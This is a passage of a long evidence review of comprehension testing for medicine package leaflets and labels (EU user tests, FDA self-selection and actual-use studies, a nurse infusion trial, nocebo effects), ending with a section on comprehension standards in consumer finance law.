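*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies and draws on these two labels to argue for "must-pass" messages. Regulators would choose these messages in advance and set a higher threshold for emergency actions and life-threatening contraindications than for storage advice. They would also require the document to pass among groups such as people with low literacy.

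This is the right response to the naloxone result, but it would be expensive. If 95% of low-literacy readers understand a message, a test would need about 250 of them to prove that at least 90% do. The naloxone study, which was already large, had 237. A regulator could afford such tests only for a short list of messages, and would have to decide which ones to include.

### Whether people choose and use the medicine correctly

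Someone can understand every line of a label and still buy a medicine that is wrong for them. The FDA can therefore also ask for self-selection studies and actual-use studies before it lets a company sell a medicine without a prescription.

A self-selection study asks people whether the medicine is suitable for them, given their own health. In the FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), the agency notes that there are several ways to calculate the result. Suppose that 200 people read the label of a medicine that people with diabetes must not take:

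| | Can take it (180) | Must not take it (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to take it | 171 | 8 |
| Decide not to take it | 9 | 12 |

Of the 200 people, 183 (91.5%) choose correctly. Of the 179 who decide to take the medicine, 171 (95.5%) are right to do so. But only 12 of the 20 people with diabetes (60%) realise that they must not take it. The company has to say before the study which of these figures will count. The FDA suggests recruiting extra people who must not take the medicine when the risk to them is the main concern. The makers of Opill, a progestin-only contraceptive pill, did this for one serious risk, with a separate study of people who had had breast cancer (Sober, Bradford and colleagues, *Evaluation of consumer self-selection*).

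Self-selection is harder than comprehension because people have to satisfy several conditions at once. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reports that more than 90% of people who read a label for lovastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, understood what the drug treated, how much to take and how often. Yet of the 209 people who decided they could start taking it straight away, FDA reviewers found that only three met all the conditions on the label, which included a particular cholesterol level as well as age, medical history and other medicines. Catlin and Brass point out that this is a lot to ask of any label and that many small deviations do no harm. But the high comprehension scores did not reveal that nearly everyone would get at least one condition wrong.

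In an actual-use study, people decide whether to buy the medicine in a setting that resembles a shop, take it home and report how they use it. For omeprazole, a heartburn drug, 91% of readers in the comprehension study knew they should take it for 14 days in a row, but 21% of people in the actual-use study did not follow the directions. Even actual-use studies may overstate how well people follow the label, because people who know researchers are watching, or who have to fill in a diary every day, are likely to be more careful than usual.

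Researchers have to simulate an emergency to test whether people can use an emergency drug. When a manufacturer applied to sell naloxone spray without a prescription, the FDA received a simulated-use study as well as evidence on the label. The agency approved two such sprays in 2023 (Jacobson and Powell, 2025, *Early Estimates of Awareness and Uptake of Over-The-Counter Naloxone*). While reviewing the application, the FDA found 58 reports of people using prescription naloxone for the wrong purpose, such as allergies or blocked sinuses. Some had just seen the words "nasal spray" on the box. These packs did not carry the new label, and 58 reports are few compared with the millions of sprays sold, though many mistakes probably go unreported. A comprehension study would miss this kind of error however many people took part, because it asks everyone to read the label first.

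Opill went through all three kinds of study. In the *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill*, nine of the 14 main messages met the 90% target, and at least 85% of readers understood each of the other five. In *Evaluation of adherence to a daily progestin-only pill*, Laurora, Henrie and colleagues then followed 883 people who used the pill for up to 24 weeks, and 85% of them reported taking it on at least 85% of days.

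However, the FDA found "improbable dosing" in the records of about a third of participants. CBS News reported the agency's concern that such results could "call into question the reliability of all of the actual use data". The FDA still approved the pill. According to Citeline's *After 'Most Difficult Part' Of Opill Decision, FDA Expects Pre-Study Tests*, the agency now expects companies to check that their self-reporting methods work before starting an actual-use study.

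## Whether tested leaflets are easier to understand

Testing and then rewriting a leaflet could make it much clearer even if the European duty to test has done little for leaflets in general. Companies may test badly, test only their newer leaflets, or find a bad sentence that the rules do not let them change. Researchers have good evidence that revision helps, but they know much less about whether the duty worked, partly because nobody seems to have given readers the same test before and after 2005.

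### What revision does to a leaflet

In 1997 the European Commission proposed a model leaflet for companies to follow. Researchers compared it with a leaflet based on good information design. Yang and colleagues call this comparison the most direct test of a prescriptive model. Two matched groups of 20 people, one for each leaflet, looked for 15 pieces of information. At least 16 of the 20 readers succeeded on three of the 15 points in the model leaflet and on eight in the redesigned one. Readers of the model leaflet had particular trouble with interactions and contraindications. The redesigned leaflet still failed on seven points, so testing was needed even with good design.

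*Package inserts and their influence on drug safety and therapy success* (Fuchs, 2006) reports a much larger German experiment that supports the same conclusion. Fuchs rewrote five leaflets and gave each participant an original and a rewritten version. In the first round, 1,105 people answered between 74.7% and 85.8% of questions correctly with the originals, and between 92.6% and 94.4% with the new versions. The new versions also cut the time they needed to find an answer by up to 35%. Because the new leaflets were both shorter and better laid out, the experiment cannot show which change mattered more.

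These two experiments show that rewriting helps. The evidence for testing comes more from examples like the fertility trial sheet and the Bondronat summary, where the writers used readers' mistakes to decide what to change. But in both cases the researchers scored the new version with the same questions that had exposed the old one's faults, so the gains may be smaller on points those questions didn't cover. A stricter trial would have one team revise a leaflet using test results and an equally good team revise it without them, then test both versions on new readers with new questions.

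Revision can help people find information, understand it, or both. For *Improving the Usability of patient information leaflets* (2010), Pander Maat and Lentz tested three leaflets, two of which followed the official template. Readers located only 75% of the topics but understood about 90% of what they found. Out of 100 attempts, about 25 failed because the reader could not find the passage, and seven or eight because the reader found it but did not understand it. By contrast, the passage about the food pipe in the Bondronat summary was easier to find than to understand, perhaps because the summary was much shorter than a full leaflet.

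Pander Maat and colleagues suspected that the template made information hard to find. They moved the instructions for taking the medicine ahead of the warnings and added more subheadings. They asked 64 British and 64 Dutch people where in the leaflet they would look for answers to everyday questions. Everyone used both templates, one filled with ordinary text and the other with dummy text that left only the headings readable.

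With ordinary text, people chose the right place for an average of 15.7 of the 21 questions with the official template and 17.3 with the new one. With dummy text, the averages were 15.1 and 15.9. Being able to read the text made no significant difference with the official template, which suggests that people relied almost entirely on the headings.

Some of the changes caused problems. New subheadings such as "Disposal" and "How long to take" helped, but a new heading about people who should check with their doctor drew readers away from the section on pregnancy. The new template also had separate subheadings for how, how much, when and how long to take the medicine, and about 15% of people chose the wrong one when they wanted to know what time of day to take a dose. Some of the test questions were unclear too. One was meant to ask whether the medicine treats epilepsy, but many people thought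 it asked whether someone who also had epilepsy could take the medicine safely, so the researchers discarded it. They had studied leaflets for years but had not foreseen any of these problems. The experiment tested only whether people could find information, because they had to point to a heading and not explain anything.

### Whether the duty made European leaflets clearer

A Swedish study published in 2005 looked at leaflets from before comprehension testing became mandatory. Patients at 24 pharmacies filled in questionnaires about the leaflets for 30 commonly prescribed medicines. They understood most of the information well, but Yang and colleagues note that they did poorly on interactions and contraindications, especially when the messages were complex and the readers older. Interactions and contraindications are among the most dangerous parts of a leaflet to misunderstand.

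Nearly a decade after the duty began, the European Commission paid for a large review. For *Study on the Package Leaflets and the Summaries of Product Characteristics*, van Dijk, Monteiro and colleagues (2014) searched the literature, surveyed interested groups across Europe and ran an online discussion among experts. They concluded that the language was often too complex and the layout not always user-friendly, and that older people and people with low literacy were worst off. Interactions and contraindications were still among the hardest subjects, along with dosage and side effects. The study also reports that people thought leaflets written since the duty began were clearer. This is the most direct support for the duty, but it reflects opinions of leaflets in general and does not measure what readers understood.

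The Commission published its own report in March 2017, four years late according to Sorgenfrei. Mezher (2017) writes in *European Commission Recommends Changes to SmPC, Package Leaflets* that the Commission also found the language "often too complex". This finding should not count as independent confirmation, because the report drew on the 2014 study and repeated some of its sentences almost word for word.

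The Commission had also considered adding a "key information" section to every leaflet, but sensibly decided that it did not have enough evidence. In an 80-person comparison that Yang and colleagues describe, readers liked a headline section, but it did not help them find or understand information. In a later test with 20 people, nearly everyone used the headline section at the start, but participants used it in only 39% of the searches for which it was relevant.

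Other researchers have tried to follow leaflets over time. The testing firm where Beime worked did a study for the German regulator of the 100 most commonly prescribed medicines. Diapharm's *Many package leaflets are still difficult to read* (2010) reports that fewer than half had an easy-to-read leaflet and only four had a very easy one. Beime called the trend positive but weak. Many of the 100 were old, successful products exempt from the testing duty, so the result reflects the exemption as much as the effect of testing.

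The same problem affects a study that looks like strong evidence against the duty. *Readability Analysis of the Package Leaflets for Biological Medicines* (Piñero-López, Modamio and colleagues, 2016) compares the leaflets for 36 medicines as they stood in 2007, 2010 and 2013. The leaflets' scores on readability formulas did not change significantly, but the leaflets became longer. The leaflet for etanercept, an arthritis drug, grew from 3,109 words to 4,555. However, the EU had authorised all 36 medicines by 2002, so their makers had to consult readers only if they changed the leaflet significantly. The study also used the Spanish versions, which may have been untested translations, and scored them with formulas that can rate nonsense as highly as a clear sentence.

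The growth in length is harder to dismiss. German leaflets had larger type and wider line spacing in 2015 than in 2005, but they were also longer, averaging 2,551 words. Companies have to add new warnings as they learn more about a medicine, and a user test gives them little reason to remove anything.

One before-and-after comparison did test readers. Sorgenfrei reports an experiment in which Wolf and colleagues put information about enalapril, a blood pressure drug, into two successive versions of the official template and a shorter template of their own. The figures show the share of answers that were correct.

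| Information about the drug | Older official template | Newer official template | Researchers' shorter template |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, full length | 76.2% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| German, shortened | 87.3% | 91.1% | 93.2% |
| English, shortened | 83.4% | 91.5% | 95.0% |

The newer official template did better than the older one in every row. The European Medicines Agency says it considers user test results when revising the template, so the duty to test may have helped even readers of untested leaflets. But shortening the German text raised scores by about 10 to 13 percentage points whichever template was used, which is more than the newer official template achieved, and real leaflets have been getting longer.

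Most member states exempted older leaflets from testing, but the UK gave companies until July 2008 to test those as well. This made a better comparison possible. Researchers could have tested British leaflets for older medicines against leaflets for the same medicines from a country with the exemption, but no study appears to have done so.

Leaflets approved under the new rules can still confuse people. For Pires and Cavaco's *Exploring the perspectives of potential consumers and healthcare professionals*, 20 lay people in Lisbon read the leaflet for the painkiller diclofenac, last approved in 2008. All but one reported something they did not understand, usually a technical term such as "dyspepsia" or "melena". The group was better educated than the Portuguese population, so a more typical group would probably have had more trouble. However, a leaflet needs much more than one unfamiliar word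 to fail the official test, and the interviewers asked for opinions instead of checking what people could do with the leaflet.

*Factors that Facilitate and Hinder the Comprehension of Patient Information Leaflets (PILs)* (Medina-Córdoba, Cadavid and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 51 studies from around the world and found mixed results on whether leaflets were clear. In several of the studies, people overestimated how much they had understood.

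The duty to test has probably improved many of the leaflets that were properly tested, because revising a leaflet after testing usually makes it easier to understand. No one knows how much the duty has improved the leaflets that Europeans find in their medicine boxes.

### Official wording that misleads

Leaflets use official terms for how often side effects occur. "Common" means that a side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and "rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, estimated their risk from either the word or the equivalent number.

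| Official term | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "common" thought the side effect was more than three times as frequent as the official maximum for that term. "Rare" misled people even more. Numbers brought the estimates much closer to the truth, although the estimate for a rare side effect, 2.1%, was still about 20 times the upper limit.

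Printing a word with the number, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)", works less well than printing the number alone. In a trial with 339 people, adding the word raised estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel that the researchers asked about, four of them significantly. People seem to read the word in its everyday sense. In a survey of 1,003 English adults, 81.2% thought that a "common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 person in 10, although the official definition sets 1 in 10 as the upper limit.

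A user test can easily miss this. If an interviewer asks how many people get a headache, a reader who points to the line and says "up to 1 in 10" has found and explained the answer. The interviewer does not ask how likely the reader now thinks a headache is. A company that did discover the problem would have little freedom to fix it, because the wording is official.

Another fault of the standard leaflet is that it omits how often people get the same symptoms without the medicine. Suppose that 8 in 100 people get headaches while taking a medicine, but 6 in 100 would have had them anyway. The leaflet calls headaches common and does not mention the 6. In *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues gave people either a standard leaflet for an invented drug or one of three alternatives that showed how often each symptom occurred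 with and without the drug. Readers of the standard leaflet could not tell how much the drug itself contributed, while readers of the alternatives did better. A standard leaflet could pass its user test on every side effect and still mislead people about the medicine's contribution, because the test covers only whether they can find and explain information that is in the leaflet.

Regulators have dealt with part of the problem. British guidance from 2005 told companies always to give a number and to use words only alongside it. It also recommended giving only the upper limit, such as "fewer than 1 in every 1,000", and the European template later adopted this approach. But an audit of 100 leaflets for frequently dispensed medicines found that only 66% used the recommended format.

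### A comparison with American Medication Guides

American law requires a leaflet called a Medication Guide for some prescription medicines with particular safety issues. Like the European leaflet, it follows a compulsory template, but its maker does not have to test it on readers. When researchers tested 449 patients on such guides, average comprehension was only 52.7%. Yang and colleagues also describe the guides as too long and difficult to read.

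The difference between this figure and the European pass mark cannot be attributed to testing alone. The American figure is an average over people and questions, while the European standard applies to each question separately, and nobody gave the two kinds of leaflet to the same readers with the same questions. Medication Guides also cover riskier medicines, whose warnings may be harder to explain, and their template opens with the most serious risks instead of the medicine's purpose. The comparison does show that a government can make a leaflet compulsory and prescribe its headings without getting one that people understand, but not how much better the guides would be if companies had to test them.

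### Criticisms of the test, and the replies

The main complaint about the test readers is that they are too few and too easy to recruit. In *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets*, Pelizzari (2024) argues that the guideline is so vague about whom to recruit that companies can end up with unrepresentative groups, and wants it to require a range of ages, literacy levels and cultural backgrounds. Several testing firms partly agreed in *Patient information on medicinal products* (2024), a joint report by three associations of medicine makers (AESGP, EFPIA and Medicines for Europe). But they said the recruitment requirements made it hard to find a diverse group, and asked to keep the flexibility they had been given during the COVID-19 pandemic.

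Testers also have a good reason not to recruit only patients who take the medicine. Knapp and colleagues explain that those patients may already know the answers, which would make a bad leaflet look good. But this does not justify leaving out people who read poorly, because a group of confident readers may never expose the faults that stop others from understanding the leaflet.

Pelizzari's other main objection is that the company that wants the leaflet to pass also runs the test or pays for it. He proposes compulsory testing by independent organisations. His evidence of bias comes mostly from drug research, where company-sponsored studies tend to report more favourable results, and he does not show that the same happens with leaflets. The suspicion is still reasonable. Diapharm, an established testing firm, wanted a certification scheme for testers because their methods were not always reliable,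 though it might well have gained from a rule that kept out cheaper rivals.

The European Commission proposed in 2017 that regulators coordinate repeated rounds of testing while they assess a medicine. According to Sorgenfrei, the European Medicines Agency replied that such testing should add to the company's own and not duplicate it. Companies would then still test their own leaflets, but a regulator would have some results that the company had not paid for.

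A similar conflict of interest affects research on leaflets beyond the Bondronat study. Raynor, Blenkinsopp and colleagues (2007) declared that Knapp, like Raynor, was a director of Luto Research. Raynor is also an author of the template experiment, for which Luto recruited the British participants, and of the study that the Commission paid for in 2014. The findings may still be right, and several are unfavourable to leaflets that had presumably passed a test. But Luto could also gain from evidence that leaflets are bad if the remedy is more testing, so a replication by researchers with no financial interest in testing would be useful.

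The critics have the stronger case on translation. Van Dijk and colleagues found that translators sometimes turn the plain language of a tested leaflet back into formal language. They suggested testing in more than one language, or translating the text back into the original language as a check. The template experiment supports them, because Dutch and British readers sometimes went to different headings for what was meant to be the same question. The Commission agreed that plain language must survive translation and asked for new guidance, but did not require a second test. Medicine makers also want clearer translation rules. Testing in all the EU's official languages would multiply the cost by more than 20. A few interviews in two or three languages would be far cheaper and would catch the worst cases.

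Regulators also sometimes demand changes at the end of the approval process, after a leaflet has passed its test. Nobody tests the new wording, so regulators are responsible for patients receiving untested text.

Companies' strongest defence is that much of what readers dislike is outside their control. The three industry associations point out that the law and the template determine the structure and much of the content. The associations want to cut the leaflet to a single page, remove manufacturers' details and drop repeated advice to ask a doctor. The Commission conceded in 2017 that the template was "too restrictive" and suggested deleting material of little use to patients.

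A rigid template has some merit, however. Patients at the industry's workshops liked finding the same structure in every leaflet, even though they found the headings confusing. In the survey for the 2014 study, most groups wanted the template to stay as strict as it was, and only industry representatives wanted more freedom. Regulators could give both sides much of what they want by keeping a common template but testing it on readers before imposing it. National regulators already depart from the current template. The MHRA tells companies to reword confusing headings, and Sorgenfrei found that the German regulator sometimes ignores the official German wording because it is hard to understand.

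Perhaps the most damaging criticism came from Klaus Menges of the German medicines agency, who reviewed the first three years of mandatory testing in Menges (2008), *Lesbarkeitsprüfungen von Packungsbeilagen*. He found that the quality of interviews varied widely and that companies concentrated too much on reaching the required percentages. Many tested mock-ups that hardly resembled the leaflet they later printed. He admitted that his sample of test reports was not representative, though his job put him in a good position to see poor ones. He called for stricter enforcement, with definite quality standards for designing, running and scoring the interviews.

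The revised guideline of 2009 described the method in more detail, but complaints about the leaflets continued. After the Commission's 2017 report, the European Medicines Agency drew up an action plan covering each recommendation. According to the industry associations, the agency lacked the resources to do everything and chose to start with electronic leaflets, which were also a priority for the companies. At workshops the associations held in Germany and France in 2020 and 2021, patients made much the same complaints as the 2014 study had recorded. One patient felt that the leaflet was a legal document that existed for liability purposes.

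## Whether leaflet testing made medicine use safer

No study has shown whether the European duty to test leaflets reduced medication errors or injuries. Most researchers have measured comprehension, which takes a few dozen volunteers and a questionnaire. Injuries are harder to study because they are relatively rare and have many causes, and hospital staff seldom record what the patient had read.

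### What researchers have measured

The 2026 review by Yang and colleagues is the most thorough search for such evidence. They found 2,817 records in four databases and kept 27 studies, each of which evaluated something a regulator had required or endorsed, such as a template, a standard phrase or a user test. They arranged the outcomes by how close they were to actual harm, starting with readability and findability, followed by comprehension, the reader's idea of the risks, behaviour, and finally errors and injuries.

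None of the 27 studies compared rates of medication errors, harmful reactions, hospital admissions or deaths. Only one randomised study measured more than what people said they believed or would do, and it used a dummy tablet.

Yang and colleagues also graded their confidence in the evidence on a standard scale from high to very low. They gave a moderate grade to the finding that better structure and revision help people find information. They graded the evidence on comprehension low, partly because the studies used different tests and pass marks. The evidence on behaviour was also graded low, and the evidence on safety very low. The reviewers had no direct evidence from which to estimate the effect on safety, so the very low grade does not mean that the effect is small.

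The review itself had no protocol registered in advance, so outsiders cannot check whether its criteria changed after the studies had been seen, though it reports that the criteria were fixed before the final screening. The search also left out specialised databases of dissertations and unpublished reports, so it could have missed a small study, but probably not a large one on injuries.

Even the effect of an ordinary leaflet is unclear. *Written information about individual medicines for consumers* (Nicolson, Knapp and colleagues, 2009) reviewed trials of such information and found some evidence that it improves knowledge. The trials were generally poor, and together they could not show whether written information changes what people do.

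### The infusion trial

The closest thing to a direct test of safety involved nurses, not patients. Nurses in more than 120 British hospital organisations use an online guide to prepare injectable medicines. *User Testing to Improve Retrieval and Comprehension of Information in Guidelines* (Jones, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) reports three rounds of interviews that tested the guide's instructions for two high-risk drugs. In each round, ten nurses were asked 17 questions. Nurses failed to find or understand the answer in 36 of 170 attempts in the first round, but in only three in the third round, after two revisions.

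Many of the problems involved arithmetic. One of the drugs, the antifungal voriconazole, comes as a powder. A nurse who adds 19 mL of liquid to 200 mg of powder gets 20 mL of solution, because the powder takes up space. Seven of the first ten nurses overlooked the extra 1 mL, which would have made the dose about 5% too small. The writers eventually replaced "10 mg in 1 mL" with "20 mL containing 200 mg", which matched how nurses thought about the vial. At the nurses' request, the writers also added a summary at the top, but they removed it after the next round because it drew attention away from smaller sections nearby.

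*User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration* (Jones, McGrogan and colleagues, 2020) then tested whether the new instructions led to fewer mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 273 nurses and midwives on duty in four hospital trusts to the current or the user-tested instructions for voriconazole. Each participant prepared an infusion in their own department and gave it to a training arm. The researchers renamed the drug "bathicillin" so that nobody could rely on memory, and put one expired vial and one vial of a different drug in the box. An observer who could not see the laptop screen recorded the errors, and seven doctors, pharmacists and nurses judged how much harm each error could have done.

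| Outcome | Current instructions (133 people) | User-tested instructions (140 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one moderate or severe error related to the instructions | 59% | 49% | 0.82 (0.66–1.02) |
| No error related to the instructions | 20% | 48% | 2.46 (1.68–3.60) |
| At least one moderate or severe error of another kind | 82% | 89% | 1.09 (0.98–1.20) |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. The risk was 18% lower with the user-tested instructions, but the interval includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. The researchers had planned for a fall from 30% to 15%, and they would have needed nearly three times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 59% to 49%.

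The second row shows a much stronger result, which is consistent with the first. With the current instructions, 28 people made only minor instruction-related errors, compared with five using the tested version. Dose errors fell from 29 to 10, and infusion speed errors from 40 to 13. The current instructions said to give the drug "over 1–3 hours (maximum rate 3 mg/kg/hour)". At the prescribed dose the infusion had to last at least two hours, but some nurses saw the "1" and gave the drug in one hour. The tested version replaced the range with a table and an equation.

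Errors in the technique for dissolving and diluting the drug did not fall, with 56 under the old instructions and 64 under the new ones. Nearly all were moderate, and they explain much of the disappointing main result. A user test can only fix problems that its questions reveal, and the 17 interview questions were mostly about facts and calculations, so the writers probably had little chance to discover what was going wrong with the handling.

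Participants felt much surer of themselves with the new instructions. Their median uncertainty score fell from 27 to 16 on a scale from 8 to 40. However, about half still made a moderate or severe error related to those instructions.

Jones and colleagues conclude that user testing reduces errors. The trial supports this for instruction-related errors of all severities combined, but did not establish it for the errors most likely to hurt someone. Raynor, who co-authored the interview study and the trial, is affiliated with the testing firm Luto Research. Randomisation and the hidden screen gave some protection against bias, though participants often revealed which version they had by what they said or did.

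The result can't be applied directly to patients. The nurses had the instructions open while they worked, had no other source of information because the drug was unfamiliar, and finished in about 12 minutes. A patient may read a leaflet once, or not at all, and then take the medicine for years. Patients also have to decide whether to take the medicine, while someone else had already made that decision for the nurses. The trial does make it more plausible that clearer text can change what people do, at least when they read it as they act.

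### What the errors might cost

The same group estimated what the tested instructions would be worth to the health service in *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines* (Jones, Franklin and colleagues, 2021). Their model covers 4,000 doses of voriconazole a year for five years. User testing cost £6,317, assuming that hospital staff do the work. Prices for complete tests are otherwise hard to find. The model predicts savings of £240,943, mainly from treating fewer injuries. It also predicts 157 fewer cases of moderate or severe harm, with an interval from 363 fewer to 13 more.

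The model estimates a 96% chance that user testing is cost-effective, but this estimate depends on numbers with little data behind them. Health is measured in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. The model counts a severe injury as a loss of 3.5 of these years and a moderate one as a loss of 0.035, so nearly all the predicted health gain comes from preventing severe injuries. The trial recorded only six severe errors, five with the old instructions and one with the new. The values for lost health came from limited data and discussion among an earlier research team.

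Nurses also made more errors in the simulation than they do on real wards. When Jones and colleagues lowered the error rate to a realistic level and halved the benefit of testing, the chance that it was cost-effective fell to 71%. Testing is cheap, so a 71% chance still makes it worth doing.

### Why a safety effect would be hard to detect

A better leaflet cannot help someone who does not read it. *Research on the Role of Patient Information Leaflets* (Humphreys and Gill, 2026), a study commissioned by the MHRA, surveyed 2,091 UK adults. Of these, 84% said they read at least some of the leaflet before taking a new medicine, but only 37% said they did so for a familiar one. People who take the same medicine for years may therefore never see a warning that the company added later. Even with a new medicine, only 59% said they read the precautions in detail. These figures are self-reported,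 so the real ones may well be lower.

The most common reason for not reading the leaflet was that people felt they already knew enough (48%). Some focus group participants threw the leaflet away because they could not fit the tablets back in the box with it.

Patients also have other sources. If a doctor or dentist prescribed a medicine, 55% would ask the prescriber how to take it safely, 53% would use the leaflet and 42% would ask the pharmacist. Only 5% would rely on the leaflet alone. An AI tool such as ChatGPT would be used by 6%. Several people in the focus groups said they would look up a medicine while still in the shop, for instance by uploading a photo of the pack to an AI search tool.

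A clearer warning may prevent few injuries, because some patients don't read it and doctors and pharmacists already protect others. In an invented example, 100,000 people start a medicine, and 2,000 of them have a condition that makes it dangerous. User testing raises the share of readers who understand the warning from 70% to 90%. If 60% read that section, 240 more people in danger understand it. If doctors and pharmacists would have stopped 80% of them from taking the medicine anyway, 48 remain. If one in ten of those would have been injured, the better leaflet prevents about five injuries. A large gain in comprehension could therefore prevent injuries without making a noticeable difference to national statistics.

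The testing requirement applied to new authorisations throughout the EU from the same date, so researchers had no member state without the rule to use as a comparison. A change in recorded injuries after 2005 could have been due to other causes, such as better prescribing, which would lower the number, or better reporting, which would raise it.

### Harm from warnings that people understand

Clearer leaflets could also make some people less safe, because a patient who understands a list of side effects may stop taking a medicine they need. In *Patient information leaflets*, Herber, Gies and colleagues (2014) report on six discussion groups with 35 German patients who had diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. One participant said, "If I see all the side effects of the drug I am already ill." In five of the groups, people described stopping their medicine after reading the leaflet.

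The groups met in 2009, and many of the leaflets may have been for older medicines that were exempt from testing. The study was also too small to show how common the problem is. In a larger survey, *Utility of patient information leaflet and perceived impact of its use*, 64.9% of respondents said that reading leaflets made them more likely to take their medicine as directed, and 8.8% said less likely, mostly because of side effects. People may misjudge how leaflets affect them, but the survey suggests that fear is not the usual response.

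Expecting a side effect can also help to cause it, which doctors call the nocebo effect. In *Positively framed risk information in patient information leaflets reduces side effect reporting* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2018), 203 healthy volunteers read a leaflet and then took a dummy tablet that they believed was a well-known medicine. Some leaflets used standard wording, such as "Common, 1 in 10 people will be affected", while the others used "Uncommon, 90% of people will not be affected". An hour later, 54.5% of those who had read the standard leaflet blamed the tablet for at least one symptom, compared with 39.2% of those who had read the other version.

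The new wording did not significantly reduce the number or severity of the symptoms that people blamed on the tablet. It also changed both the label and the number, replacing "common" with "uncommon" and giving the share of people who would not be affected. Under the official scale, a side effect that affects 1 person in 10 is not uncommon, so regulators could hardly adopt that version. Changing the number alone may be enough, however. The review *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* describes an experiment with patients having a flu vaccination. Those told that 60% of people would not get a sore arm reported fewer side effects afterwards, and missed less work, than those told that 40% would.

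*Nocebo effects of a simplified package leaflet* (Prediger, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot trial in Cologne with 102 patients who were to take ibuprofen after orthopaedic surgery. The trial's plain-language leaflet listed only the stomach trouble that ibuprofen itself causes, in about 1 person in 100, while the standard leaflet listed such complaints as very common. Side effects occurred in 24% of patients with the standard leaflet, 17% with the simplified one and 12% with no leaflet. With so few patients, chance could easily explain these differences. Staff had asked the 69 patients who got a leaflet to read it carefully, but only 52 did.

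An ordinary user test would not detect any of this, because the interviewer asks whether readers can find and explain the side effects, but not whether they would still take the medicine. Herber and colleagues want the European guideline to also include a test of readers' emotional reactions. This would be worth trying if companies could not use it to tone down warnings that ought to worry people. Some patients are right to stop taking a medicine, and a safety study has to distinguish them from those who give up a useful treatment out of fear.

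### A study that could settle the question

Most member states exempt older medicines from testing, so patients in a trial's control group could receive the untested leaflet they would have got anyway. Manufacturers could send packs with a revised leaflet to one group of pharmacies after another, in random order, until all had switched. Yang and colleagues recommend this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, and several others because none of them requires withholding information from anyone.

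To separate the benefit of testing from the benefit of rewriting, the trial should compare each existing leaflet with two revisions by equally good writers, only one of which uses test results.

Researchers would register their outcomes in advance and follow patients through prescription and hospital records. They would count dangerous combinations of medicines, overdoses, calls to poison centres and hospital admissions, as well as patients who stopped a treatment they needed. They should also ask a sample of patients at home whether they had read the leaflet and what they remembered. If injuries did not fall, the answers would help show whether patients had not read the new leaflet, had not understood it, or had understood it and carried on as before.

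A trial of whether tested leaflets prevent serious mishaps would have to be very large. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a serious mishap each year and a tested leaflet prevents a fifth of these, researchers would need about 350,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more because patients at the same pharmacy tend to be alike.

A cheaper option is to use past data from the UK, where companies had to test older leaflets too. Researchers could compare trends in poisonings and admissions for those medicines with trends for the same medicines in countries that kept older leaflets exempt. Countries record injuries differently, which would make the answer less certain, but the data may already exist.

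Even a very small effect could justify the cost of testing. In the voriconazole model, treating a moderate injury costs about £1,250, so a £6,317 test would pay for itself by preventing about five such injuries. Commercial tests may cost more, but the number they would need to prevent would probably still be far too small to detect for a single medicine. A trial would have to include many medicines and estimate the average benefit of testing their leaflets.

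## Comprehension standards in consumer and financial law

A medicine company tests its leaflet before the medicine goes on sale, on people who may never take it. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the law professor Lauren Willis proposes a more demanding rule for banks, insurers and other firms that sell to the public. These firms would have to prove, through regular independent tests of their real customers, that enough of those customers understand what they have bought. A firm could achieve this however it liked, for instance with a clearer form, a video, a text message or a simpler product.

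One of Willis's examples is the overdraft fee that a US bank charges when a card payment takes an account below zero. The law already makes banks disclose the fee, but does not ensure that customers have it in mind when they pay for something. Her rule might require that at least 80% of the people who pay the fee know that it exists and how much it is when they decide whether to make the card payment. An auditor would check this by surveying a random sample of customers who had just incurred the fee.

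Willis compares this to pollution law. A government can tell a factory which filter to put in its chimney, or it can limit the factory's emissions and let it find the cheapest way to comply. She prefers the limit because firms know more about their own business than regulators do and can adapt faster. She also notes that an emissions limit is an intermediate target, since the aim is to protect people's health. Customer comprehension is also an intermediate target, a surrogate outcome for good decisions.

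The timing of the test also matters. New Zealand set performance standards for buildings but did not keep checking them after construction, and ended up with a serious leaky-building problem. A leaflet tested only once, before the medicine is sold, has a similar weakness because nobody checks whether patients still understand it years later.

### Why Willis expects disclosure to fail

Critics of compulsory disclosure usually blame readers' limited attention, but Willis puts more weight on what firms do once a disclosure rule is in force. When the phone company AT&T added a clause sending customers' disputes to arbitration instead of court, it used market research to design a mailing that most customers would not open or would not read past the cover letter. In a privacy experiment, a reminder just before people chose whether to reveal personal information made them more careful, but a 15-second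 delay between the reminder and the choice removed the effect.

Competition can push even well-meaning firms to hide their charges. When US banks tried to replace some of their overdraft income with a visible monthly fee for debit cards, customers left. Some didn't expect to pay overdraft fees, so they thought the new accounts were more expensive than they were. Others never went overdrawn and were happy to have free accounts funded by other people's fees. A bank that explains its charges honestly may therefore lose business to one that hides them, unless the same comprehension rule applies to both.

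These examples show that firms can defeat a disclosure, but not how often they do. Willis also cites a study of card statements that began to show how much to pay to clear the debt in three years. More cardholders then paid at least that much, but the researchers could not tell whether people had repaid more overall.

### The mortgage forms that a regulator tested

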